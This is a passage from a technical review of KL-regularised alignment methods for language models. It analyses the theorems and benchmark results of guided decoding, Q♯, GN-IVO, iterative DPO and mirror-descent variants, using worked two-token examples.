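The proof of the second term also has a gap. Fitting by least squares controls the error on prefixes like those in the training data, which in round t come from π_t. The proof instead states the bound for prefixes from the frozen model and then uses the frozen model's coverage. This is justified only if every later policy covers the best response at least as well as the frozen model does, and a later policy can cover it worse. In the two-token example, if A always earns 4.9 instead of 0.5, one round with β = 0.5 almost eliminates B, because B is worth only 0.05 under the reference.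 This raises κ, measured from the new policy, from 200 to about 16,400. The theorem's schedule for T = 3 starts at β = 1.61, which lowers κ to 116, but the proof does not show that the schedule lowers κ in general.

### The comparison with best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is the usual benchmark for methods that leave the weights alone. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution when no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that one response from the reference scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The probability that best-of-N returns y is then

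F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

The first term is the probability that all N samples score no higher than y, and the second subtracts the cases where they all score lower. Beirami and colleagues use this to prove that the KL is at most log N − (N−1)/N, a formula many papers had treated as the exact value. If the reference has two equally likely responses, the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. They also prove that best-of-N beats a fresh response from the reference at most N/(N+1) of the time.

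In the two-token example, best-of-16 finds a successful B 7.7% of the time. Its raw reward is 0.85, its KL is 0.78 (the formula gives 1.84), and its J_β is 0.07. Best-of-N needs about 425 complete responses to match the J_β of 4.47 that IRO reaches after two rounds with β = 1. Its KL is then 4.39, close to IRO's 4.37, so in this example the two methods differ mainly in how much text they must generate.

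Zhang and colleagues try to measure that difference in general. In their idealised setting, one response is best, and each method draws its candidates uniformly from all possible text. Guided search builds the response in chunks of L tokens. It keeps K partial responses, called beams, and samples B continuations of each. The weighted sum of the value functions is close to the optimal value, so whenever the right chunk is among the candidates, the search recognises it. Let H/L be the number of chunks. To have the same chance of finding the best response, best-of-N must generate more tokens by a factor of

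(BK)^(H/L − 1)

For B = K = 4, L = 16 and H = 48, there are three chunks. Best-of-N needs 4,096 responses, or 196,608 tokens, which is 16² = 256 times the 768 tokens that guided search generates. With three value functions, guided search makes 144 value evaluations, while best-of-N makes 4,096 reward evaluations.

These figures describe events that almost never happen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each method's chance of finding the best 48-token response is about 10⁻²²². The factor also grows with length, reaching about 10¹⁵³ at the 2,048-token limit in one of the experiments.

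The proof also overcounts the candidates that continue the right prefix. It assumes that all BK do, but after the first chunk the search divides the candidates among K different beams, so only B continue the right one. Correcting this changes the factor to B^(H/L − 1), which is 16 in the same case.

A real model does not draw text uniformly, so suppose it writes each of the three right chunks with probability 0.1. Guided search then finds the best response 9.6% of the time, and best-of-N needs about 101 responses, or roughly six times as many tokens, to do as well. That would still be a useful saving, but it depends on the value functions ranking the candidates correctly, and one round may not be enough for this. In the two-token example, V_0 gives A a value of 0.5 and B only 0.05, although the best response starts with B. After two rounds, the summed values are 1.0 for A and 3.05 for B,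 so a search using both networks keeps B.

### The system in the experiments

The tested version of IRO differs from the policy in the theorem in several ways:

| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Sample each token after reweighting the whole vocabulary | Beam search over 16-token chunks sampled from the frozen model |
| Final response | The one that the policy samples | The completed candidate that the reward model scores highest |
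| Training data after round one | Samples from the current policy | Winning responses from the search |
| Rounds | Any number T | Up to three |
| β | Grows as √(t+1) | Fixed at 1 for summaries; 1, 2, 2.5 for instruction following |

The search ranks candidates by the weighted sum of values and leaves out the frozen model's log-probability, because the frozen model has already influenced which candidates appear. Only the ratios between the β values therefore affect which beams the search keeps, and β no longer controls how strongly KL divergence is penalised.

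The search also limits the drift that the theorem allows. With B = K = 4, it starts from 16 chunks and samples four continuations of each surviving beam. It can make a four-chunk response at most 16 × 4³ = 1,024 times as likely as under ordinary sampling from the frozen model at the same temperature. The KL is therefore at most log 1,024, or 6.9 nats, however many value functions the developer adds. Each additional chunk raises this limit by 1.4 nats. Zhang and colleagues report rewards and win rates but no KL from the frozen model, so their results do not show how J_β changed.

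Training on winning responses biases the later value functions. In the two-token example, B's true value after the first round is 3.0. But a failed B scores less than A, so the reward model picks it only if every candidate is a failed B. Nearly all the training responses that start with B are therefore successes, and the next network learns a value close to 5 for B. The proof of the value-error term doesn't apply here because it requires labels that are correct on average for the current policy.

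### Results on summaries and instructions

The first experiment used Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to write TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. Value networks with 1 billion parameters guided both models. A 1-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training scores. A separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o-mini evaluated the results on 300 test posts, with GPT-4o-mini comparing each summary to one written by a person.

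Both the win rate and the larger reward model's score rose over the three rounds. By the third round, IRO beat best-of-16 and DPO with both models. Its win-rate lead over DPO was 14 points for the small model but 2 for the large one. With 300 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

For instruction following, value networks with 7 billion parameters guided the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct. They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with rated responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4's responses to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0:

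| Method | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 30.71% | 43.11% |
| ARGS (reward model applied to partial responses) | 30.62% | 43.02% |
| Weak-to-strong search (guided by a small model's log-ratios) | 36.20% | 45.37% |
| Best-of-16 | 39.61% | 47.45% |
| IRO, one round | 41.06% | 49.00% |
| IRO, two rounds | 42.20% | 49.75% |
| IRO, three rounds | 43.11% | 49.77% |

The final figure for the 8B model is 43.80% in the abstract but 43.11% in the detailed results. The higher number already appears in the abstract of a workshop version (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, in *Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time*) and may be left over from there.

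Most of the improvement comes from selecting among candidates with a reward model. On the 8B model, best-of-16 with the same reward model accounts for 8.9 of the 12.4 points. The first value function adds about 1.5, and the two later rounds together add 2.1. On the 70B model, the later rounds add only 0.8, nearly all of it in round two, and the win rate without length control falls from 49.19% to 49.07% in round three. A win rate from 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so no gain between successive rounds is convincing on its own. However, comparisons between rounds are more precise than this standard error implies because the rounds share the same prompts.

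A direct comparison gives stronger evidence that value guidance helps. After three rounds, IRO had a length-controlled win rate against best-of-16's responses of 57.0% with the 8B model and 55.6% with the 70B model. Zhang and colleagues matched the two methods on generated tokens but not on total computation, since the guided search also runs up to three value networks, each nearly as large as the 8B model.

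Searching more candidates helped most after several rounds. Best-of-N levelled off early as the number of candidates grew, and the first round's value function did comparatively poorly at large budgets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the value function's poor result to limited training data and say later rounds corrected it. Reference values may also be at fault, because a wider search follows them more closely.

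More training data helped most when the search chose between short chunks. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,024 to 8,192 raised the first round's win rate against best-of-16 from 48.6% to 59.9% with 16-token chunks, and from 53.6% to 56.2% with 64-token chunks. As in Controlled Decoding, the search can still choose well between longer chunks with a less accurate value function.

The best setting for β varied between tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 in the first round and varied it in the second. On summaries, a β of 1 worked best, but it was also the lowest value they tried. On instructions, they tried values from 0.6 to 2.5, and those from 1.5 to 2 worked best.

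They also compared ways of choosing chunks on 200 AlpacaEval prompts, with a reward model judging each against best-of-16. Plain beam search won 56.0% of comparisons, counting ties as half. A version that groups identical candidates and prefers beams from different groups won 64.0% and became the standard method. Sampling chunks in proportion to exp(value/temperature), which is closer to the policy in the theorem, won 63.0% at a temperature of 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.7.

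## Q♯ and Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization: learning the optimal regularised value

Reweighting the original model by exp(V*/β) gives the optimal policy in one step, so a developer who can estimate V* directly doesn't need a series of improving policies. Soft policy iteration can take as many rounds as a response has tokens, because each round's values describe only the current policy. For text, V* depends only on the rewards of the original model's completions, which the developer can sample from the start.

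Q♯, a 2025 method, learns V* this way and uses it to guide a frozen model. Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization (GN-IVO), from 2026, trains the model's weights and infers the values by comparing responses to the same prompt.

### The value as an average over the reference's completions

Let s′ be the prefix s with token a added. Dividing the token-level formula for V* by β and taking exponentials gives

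exp(V*(s)/β) = Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(V*(s′)/β), summing over tokens a

The right-hand side is an average over the reference's next token. Each term in it is itself an average over the token after that, and so on to the end of the response, where V* equals the reward. Therefore

V*(s) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)], averaging over the reference's completions of s

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, present this as a known result and build their method on it.

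In the two-token example with β = 1, the average reward after B is 0.05, but the average of exp(reward) is 0.01 × 148.4 + 0.99 = 2.474, whose logarithm is B's regularised value, 0.906. For A, exp(reward) is always 1.649. The reference gives A and B equal probability, so the reweighted probability of B is 2.474/(1.649 + 2.474) = 0.60. After B, the same calculation gives success a probability of 1.484/2.474, which is also 0.60. These probabilities define π*, which soft policy iteration took two rounds to reach.

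The derivation assumes that adding a token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix. This holds when the model generates plain text, but not when an agent waits for a search result or a user's reply. Suppose chance, rather than the model's next token, decides whether B succeeds. No policy can then raise B's success rate, so B's optimal value is 0.05, but the formula still gives 0.906. The formula would therefore overvalue gambles whose outcome the model cannot control.

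### How Q♯ learns the values

Q♯ trains a network to predict the distribution of the final reward if the reference completes the response. When answers are simply right or wrong, the network outputs one number, p, the probability that the reference's completion will be right, and the training loss is cross-entropy. For other rewards it outputs a histogram. The guided policy multiplies each token's probability by the average of exp(reward/β) under the predicted distribution, which for right-or-wrong answers is

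1 − p + p exp(1/β)

The predicted distribution does not involve β, so the developer can change β while generating text without retraining the network.

At small β this weight is nearly proportional to p. For example, if β = 0.1 and the reference succeeds with probability 0.5 after one token and 0.9 after another, Q♯ multiplies the odds of the better token by 1.8. Controlled Decoding, which puts the average reward in the exponent, multiplies them by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. Both tokens are promising, so such a strong preference adds a lot of KL for little extra reward.

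The first round of training data consists of responses from the reference policy. In later rounds, the guided policy writes each response up to a random position, and the reference policy writes the rest. The network trains on every prefix after the switch, with the final reward as the label. The reference policy has to finish the response because the formula averages over that policy's completions. Prefixes before the switch get no label because the guided policy wrote part of what follows them.

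This procedure trains the network on prefixes that the guided policy reaches and the reference seldom does. Old data also stays useful because the correct label for a prefix never changes in Q♯, so each round adds its data to the pool. In Iterative Value Refinement, the guided policy generates the completions, so the first round's labels soon go out of date.

### What the convergence theorem bounds

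Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for a slightly different version, in which the software inserts a uniformly random token at the switch. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and a network that can represent the true reward distribution. It also assumes a training procedure whose prediction loss, summed over all rounds, stays close to that of the true distribution. If there are K rounds and |F| functions the network can represent, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

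Σₖ [J_β(π*) − J_β(πₖ)] ≤ c A R (√(S L) + M L), where L = log(|F|/δ)

Here c is an unspecified constant, A is the number of possible tokens and R is the largest possible reward, which must be at least β. S measures how much exp(r/β) varies between completions of the same prefix. It is the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean, averaged over prefixes and summed over positions and rounds. M is the largest value of exp((R − Q*)/β) at any prefix and token.

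S grows at most in proportion to K, so the average gap per round shrinks like 1/√K. If completions of the same prefix nearly always earn the same reward, S is close to zero and the average gap shrinks like 1/K. The theorem proves convergence on average but not monotonic improvement. It does not bound the gap in each round, so J_β can fall from one round to the next, and the last policy can be worse than an earlier one.

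The factor A makes the bound very loose for language. Zhou and colleagues ran two rounds, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and every other factor set to 1, the bound guarantees an average gap below 1 only after ten billion rounds.

The paper also gives a simpler bound for right-or-wrong answers, which replaces M with the largest value of 1/p and so avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. But this maximum is taken over every prefix and token, including the last token of a wrong answer, where p is zero, so the bound is infinite unless the reference always answers correctly. The general theorem still applies, with M equal to exp(1/β) for right-or-wrong answers, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

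Another of their theorems compares Q♯ with Controlled Decoding on a small tree similar to the two-token example. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. Under the reference, the right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. As β approaches zero, Controlled Decoding again chooses the left branch, while Q♯ always goes right and gets a reward of 1. Zhou and colleagues say that Q♯'s KL approaches log(1/p_R), where p_R is the reference's probability of going right, but this omits the log 20 added by the next choice. With equally likely branches, Q♯'s KL is log 40, or 3.69, while Controlled Decoding's is 0.69.

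Their broader conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. A policy with more reward than π* and no more KL would have a higher J_β, which is impossible because π* maximises J_β. With exact values, Q♯ therefore achieves the highest reward possible without more KL.

### Planted shortcuts and mathematics problems

The first experiment used star graphs, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The model has to write the path to a given goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan had shown that ordinary next-token training teaches the model a shortcut. It picks the first node at random and follows that path to its end, so with d paths it is right 1/d of the time. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 graphs to produce the shortcut, then tried to remove it with another 200,000.

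Q♯ raised test accuracy to nearly 100%. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and RPO, a variant of DPO, stayed at 1/d or below, and DPO fell to zero on two of the three kinds of graph. This is good evidence that guiding a frozen model can fix a fault that changing its weights does not. It is only weak evidence that regularised values help, because Controlled Decoding did about as well. Once the model has chosen the first node, the rest of the path is fixed, so the reward no longer varies and the raw and regularised values agree. The training data also contained the correct path for every graph, so training the value network did not depend on the reference model generating that path.

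The mathematics experiments are a better test. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 network guided two 8-billion-parameter models, with β = 0.1 and 16 sampled solutions per training question. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems, of which the test used 500. The table gives the accuracy of a single sampled answer, with the KL from the original model in nats:

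| Test and guided model | Original model | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% (KL 6.39) | 78.4% (KL 2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% (KL 7.43) | 85.1% (KL 3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% (KL 15.27) | 27.1% (KL 7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% (KL 26.8) | 46.7% (KL 8.69) |

Q♯'s lead in accuracy over Controlled Decoding is small. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the lead on GSM8K is 0.6 points. The difference in KL is much clearer, since Q♯'s KL was less than half of Controlled Decoding's in every case. When Zhou and colleagues varied β on GSM8K validation questions, Q♯ was also more accurate at a given KL, and strong guidance from Controlled Decoding made the model worse than it was with no guidance.

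Q♯'s learned policy still differs from π*. For a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, the formula for π* implies that its KL from the reference cannot exceed 6.7 nats on any question. Q♯'s average KL on MATH was above that limit for both models. The excess could come from small errors in the values, repeated over hundreds of tokens, or from the reduced temperature and truncated sampling used in the tests.

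The same 1-billion-parameter network raised the MATH accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. For Llama 3 70B the gain was about one point. If a developer can generate eight answers per question, selecting among them improves accuracy more than guiding a single answer. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 78.4% with one guided answer and 85.9% when the value network picked the best of eight unguided answers. A plain majority vote did just as well as the value network's selection.

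Ablations on validation questions support the design. Training on every prefix after the switch, rather than only the first, added 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. Replacing the distributional loss with squared error lowered the scores by 0.9 and 2.0 points. A second round of data added a little over one point on each benchmark, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

### Inferring values from a group of responses

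A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, lists value-based methods among the "largely unexplored" options for language models and finds that most work uses policy gradients without a value network. GN-IVO also has no value network, but it derives its training loss from V*.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, start from the probability that a response begins with a given prefix s. Adding up π*(y) over all responses that begin with s gives

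π*(s) = π_ref(s) exp(V*(s)/β) / Z

Rearranging the formula gives V*(s)/β = log(π*(s)/π_ref(s)) + log Z. The values can therefore be computed from the probabilities under π* and π_ref, up to a constant that is the same for every prefix of a prompt's responses.

To train the policy without knowing that constant, the software samples K responses to one prompt and cuts them all at the same random position, which leaves prefixes s₁ to s_K. Let ρᵢ be the ratio of the new policy's probability of sᵢ to the reference's. The loss for the group is

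−Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) log(ρᵢ / (ρ₁ + … + ρ_K))

where rᵢ is the reward of the complete response. Multiplying every ρ by the same number changes nothing, so Z drops out.

The loss is correct because exp(rᵢ/β), averaged over the reference's completions of sᵢ, equals exp(V*(sᵢ)/β). On average, the loss is therefore a cross-entropy between each prefix's true share of the group's exponentiated value and the share the policy gives it, which is lowest when the two shares are equal. If they are equal in every possible group, ρ must be proportional to exp(V*/β) among prefixes of the same length.

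Choi and colleagues say the values are right up to a constant in this sense. The constant may differ between prompts and prefix lengths, but all candidates for the next token produce prefixes of the same length, so it cancels in normalisation and does not affect the policy. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy.

### How the algorithm differs from the theorem

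The theorem assumes that the reference stays fixed until training has minimised the loss, but the algorithm uses the previous iteration's policy as the reference, so it changes every iteration. A moving reference lets the policy drift from the original model, though Choi and colleagues also add a separate penalty on KL divergence from that model. The theorem does not cover the loss with this penalty included.

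For stability, the algorithm also divides each weight exp(rᵢ/β) by the sum of the weights in its group. This is harmless if the loss uses only complete responses, because it just rescales each group's loss, but it biases the result for shorter prefixes. In a group with one response that starts with A and one that starts with B, B's share of the weight is 0.989 if B's response succeeds and 0.378 if it fails, which averages to 0.384 at the reference's 1% success rate. The correct share is 0.60. The normalisation limits the influence of rare successes, which give B its high regularised value.

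The pseudocode has one gradient step per group of responses, and this weakens the link to V* further. When the step begins, the policy and its reference are identical, so every ρ is 1. The update then follows

Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/K) × the gradient of log π(sᵢ)

where wᵢ is response i's share of the group's weight. Every token in the prefix gets the same credit, and averaging over random cut positions only makes the credit smaller for later tokens. The update therefore resembles GRPO's, with a different formula for each response's advantage, and cannot tell good tokens from bad ones within a single response. In the example with groups of two, the first step lowers the probability of B on average, although π* raises it.

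### GN-IVO's results

The mathematics experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and tested them on five harder problem sets. With greedy decoding, the Qwen model matched or beat every baseline on all five, but several of its leads were very small. It scored 62.5% on AMC 2023, against 60.0% for GRPO, and 30.0% on AIME 2024, against 26.6%. Each of these leads amounts to one problem, since a single problem counts for 2.5 points on AMC and 3.3 on AIME. The Llama model solved three more AMC problems than the best baselines but scored 17.3% against GRPO's 18.8% on Olympiad-Bench, a larger set.

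The text-generation results are stronger. The table shows average rewards for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group:

| Method | Helpful assistant | Reddit summaries | Prompts for an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 1.064 | 2.907 | 0.372 |
| RLOO | 1.528 | 3.181 | 0.349 |
| GRPO | 2.013 | 2.337 | 0.358 |
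| GN-IVO, complete responses only | 2.562 | 3.398 | 0.371 |
| GN-IVO, random prefixes | 3.370 | 3.347 | 0.384 |

Using random prefixes helped on two of the three tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute this to finer credit assignment, but if they took one step per group, the greater weight on early tokens is a more likely cause. For each method they report the best test score from three training runs, which favours methods whose results vary. The test scores come from the same reward models used in training. They don't report the KL from the initial model, so we can't tell from the table whether J_β rose.

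GN-IVO's advantage over GRPO was largest with two responses per group, and both methods improved as groups grew to 16. Among values of β from 0.1 to 1.0, the two lowest, 0.1 and 0.2, gave the highest rewards.

### When good completions are rare

The formula for V* turns a planning problem into an average, but a few rare completions can dominate that average. After B in the example, successes are 1% of completions but supply 60% of the average of exp(reward) at β = 1, and 99.6% at β = 0.5. A sample with no successes therefore misses most of B's value.

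With 16 completions of B, there is an 85% chance that none succeeds. The estimated value is then 0, and the policy gives B a probability of 0.38. If exactly one succeeds, the estimate rises to 2.3 and the probability to 0.86. Neither probability is close to the correct 0.60. It takes about 300 completions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Estimating the average of exp(reward) with a standard error of 10%, or about 0.1 in the value, takes about 3,500 completions at β = 1 and 9,800 at β = 0.5.

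The number levels off near 9,900 as β falls further, because successes are never rarer than 1%. The problem is much worse for continuous rewards, because a smaller β shifts the weight towards ever rarer responses. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, reaching the same 10% accuracy takes about 170 completions at β = σ, 5,400 at β = σ/2 and 810,000 at β = σ/3.

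A value network needs fewer samples at each prefix because it can learn from similar prompts, but it still needs enough successes overall. Collecting data with the guided policy, as Q♯ does, doesn't supply them, because the reference always finishes the response and still completes B successfully only 1% of the time. Q♯ also discards training questions whose 16 sampled solutions are all right or all wrong. A question that the reference solves 1% of the time passes this filter 15% of the time, and when it does, its samples have an average success rate of 6.7%. Part of this overestimate cancels when candidate tokens are compared, but the network learns nothing from the many hard questions that the filter removes.

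In principle, importance sampling avoids the problem by letting another policy generate the completions and multiplying each one's weight by the ratio of its probability under the reference to its probability under that policy. If π* generated them, every completion of B would give exactly 2.474, so a single sample would be enough. But this requires already having a policy close to π*, and the ratios become erratic over long responses when the policies differ. Zhou and colleagues avoid importance sampling because of its high variance. GN-IVO instead makes successes more common by moving its reference towards them each round, but this also moves the reference away from the original model.

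The difficulty also affects methods that do not estimate values. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, discuss a lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved in 2025. In the worst case, any algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for J_β must sample from the model a number of times at least proportional to the smaller of two quantities: the largest ratio of π*'s probability for a response to the reference's, and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. In the example at β = 1, these are 72 and 148.

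Yuan and Xie propose giving the model the current state instead of the full history. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, many sequences of moves lead to the same position. A model that reads the whole history must learn about each sequence separately, while one that reads only the current position can combine what it learns from all of them. With the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, Qwen3-4B solved 2.5% of Sokoban puzzles when it read the history and 76.1% when it read the position. The method requires a compact description of the current state, which most open-ended writing lacks.

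## Iterative preference optimisation and self-rewarding: fitting the reweighted policy into the model's weights

Training the reweighted policy into the model's weights removes the need for a value network to guide each response. GN-IVO does this training with numerical rewards for a group of responses, while preference optimisation needs only a judgement of which of two responses is better. Developers often repeat the training in rounds. Some measure KL from the original model in every round and others measure it from the latest model, and this choice changes what each round can be expected to improve.

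### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model of human choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring response y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The rearranged formula for π* gives each reward as β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the intractable term β log Z is the same for both and cancels in the difference. Putting a trainable policy π in place of π* then gives a loss for each labelled pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

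−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

This is the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Its gradient raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In the two-token example with β = 1, a successful B has 4.5 more reward than A, so people should prefer it 98.9% of the time. Its probability under π* is 72 times its probability under the reference, while the same ratio for A is 0.8. Dividing 72 by 0.8 gives 90, whose natural logarithm is 4.5, the difference in reward.

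Rafailov and colleagues prove that this way of writing the reward can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. With unlimited comparisons covering every response, and a network that can represent π*, one training run therefore reaches the maximum of J_β.

With limited data, the loss constrains the policy much less. It depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so both responses can lose probability to others that never appear in the data. If every label for a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, for any β. In the example, only about 1% of pairs sampled from the reference contain a successful B. A small dataset may have only one such comparison, which the network can fit best by making the gap infinite.

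### New pairs each round

Iterative versions sample new pairs from the current policy, collect preferences and train again. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version in which the reference is always the original model. If the reward is known exactly, the first round gives π* and later rounds change nothing. Further rounds help only because new comparisons improve the estimate of the reward, especially for responses that the original model rarely writes.

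Other versions use the latest policy as the reference for the next round, so the effective penalty on KL divergence from the original model falls with every round. Xiong and colleagues point out that such methods in effect maximise the unregularised reward.

He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, identify this second kind of iteration as a proximal-point method. Such a method minimises a function by repeatedly minimising the function plus a penalty for distance from the current point. Here the function is the negative of the expected reward and the distance is KL(π‖π_t), so each round chooses

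π_{t+1} = the policy that maximises E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_t)

This is MPO's reweighting with whole responses as the actions, so an exact round cannot lower the raw reward if the reward function stays the same from round to round.

The main theorem for iterative DPO concerns the last policy instead. With N labelled pairs per round, and leaving out constants and logarithms, He and colleagues bound its shortfall from the highest possible raw reward by

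β/T + (1/β) √(T (κ₀ + … + κ_T)/N)

The coverage constant κ_t is the maximum of a ratio over all responses. The numerator is the product of a response's probabilities under the learned and ideal final policies, and the denominator is the square of its probability under π_t. In the two-token example, κ₀ approaches 200², or 40,000. If the coverage constants stayed the same, the second term would grow in proportion to T, so extra rounds would eventually make the bound worse.

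The theorem also assumes that reweighting any policy in the allowed class gives another policy in the class, and that the log-ratio between any two policies in the class stays within a fixed limit. These assumptions conflict unless all responses to a prompt have the same reward, because repeated reweighting drives the probability of every inferior response towards zero. Using a separate class for each round would avoid the conflict, but the limit would have to grow with the number of rounds.

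He and colleagues also add momentum, which pushes each new policy further in the direction of the last change. This replaces β with (1−α)β in their bound, where α is the strength of the momentum. Ordinary iterative DPO with its β lowered by the same factor has the same bound, so the theorem doesn't show that momentum is better than taking larger steps.

### Three rounds on one model

He and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with about 20,000 prompts in each round. A separate model called PairRM ranked the sampled responses, and the highest and lowest formed a training pair. The table shows the results without momentum on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, which gives marks out of 10 for 80 two-turn questions:

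| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average length in characters | MT-Bench, all eight tasks | MT-Bench, five general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.11% | 1,676 | 7.64 | 9.14 |
| One | 25.35% | 2,369 | 7.63 | 9.31 |
| Two | 26.92% | 2,529 | 7.52 | 9.17 |
| Three | 29.95% | 2,736 | 7.43 | 9.14 |

The AlpacaEval score rises in every round while the overall MT-Bench score falls. On the five general tasks, the first round's gain has disappeared by the third. The averages imply that the score on the other three tasks (mathematics, coding and reasoning) fell from 5.14 to 4.58. He et al. explain that the training prompts were not designed for mathematics or code. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so part of the decline may be due to chance.

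Neither benchmark measures the quantity in the theorem, which here would be the reward behind PairRM's rankings. He et al. say that PairRM tends to choose longer responses and that this effect accumulates as the model trains on its own output. With momentum, the model from the third round scored 31.73% on AlpacaEval and 7.53 on MT-Bench, and its responses averaged 2,950 characters.

### Mirror descent with the average reward

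When numerical rewards are available, a developer can fit the same proximal step by regression, without using pairs. The exact update satisfies

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z_t, where Z_t is the average of exp(r/β) under π_t

The software can sample responses from π_t and train the network's log-ratios to match the right-hand side, but Z_t is hard to estimate from a few responses. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut used to train Kimi K1.5 and K2, which replaces β log Z_t with the average reward. The target for each log-ratio becomes (r(y) − average reward)/β.

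This is accurate when β is large, but for small β the two targets differ greatly. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β = 0.1 and a success rate of 10%. The shortcut's target would multiply the probability of each right answer by exp(9), about 8,100, although no policy can raise the total probability of right answers more than tenfold. The network can only approximate this target, because its probabilities must add up to one.

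Xu and colleagues work out the compromise exactly. Its formula involves the Lambert W function, the inverse of w exp(w), but the result is also the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_t) − (c/2β) χ²(π‖π_t)

Here χ² is the average, under π_t, of (π(y)/π_t(y) − 1)², and c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up. The χ² term strongly penalises large increases in probability. For right-or-wrong rewards with success rate p, its coefficient approaches p(1−p)/2 as β approaches zero, so it still limits the update after the KL penalty has vanished. Solving the equations for β = 0.1 shows how much this slows the first round when right answers are rare:

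| Success rate before | After the exact KL update | After the average-reward update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 75% |
| 50% | above 99.99% | 99.7% |

The slower update is more robust to small samples. Suppose one of 16 sampled answers is right, and the software estimates Z_t for each answer from the other 15. The regression target with log Z_t then lowers the probability of every wrong answer by a factor of about 1,500, on the evidence of one success. With the average reward, the target lowers each by about half.

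Because π_t pays neither penalty, an exact average-reward update cannot lower the raw reward. Xu and colleagues also prove a one-round bound that allows for errors. If R is the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the exact update would remove at least a fraction η of the shortfall, then with high probability

1 − R(π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η)(1 − R(π_t)) + error

The reward rises whenever the error, which includes sampling noise and incomplete optimisation, is less than η(1 − R(π_t)). This condition becomes harder to meet as the policy improves. The theorem treats one prompt at a time and assumes a finite class of policies that contains the exact update and has bounded log-ratios. Under these conditions, raw reward is guaranteed to rise in a single round, but J_β could still fall because the reference moves.

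On the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.6% when trained with the average-reward method at its best settings, and 13.8% with GRPO. An ordinary policy gradient on fresh samples reached 18.5% but took about 4.5 times as long per token. The regression with an estimated log Z_t was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β, as the analysis suggests. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average-reward method and GSPO, a later variant of GRPO, both scored 44.0%.

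### Guarantees with a fixed reference

Xiong and colleagues analyse J_β itself, always measuring KL from the original model. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. They also assume that the developer can compute the best policy for any estimated reward exactly, so their theorems don't account for errors in training the network.

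For a fixed dataset, their method lowers reward estimates that the data leave uncertain. One version measures this uncertainty relative to the reference policy's average features. With high probability, a single update from the reference policy then produces a policy with a J_β at least as high as the reference's, however poor the coverage. How close the policy gets to π* still depends on how well the data cover π*'s responses.

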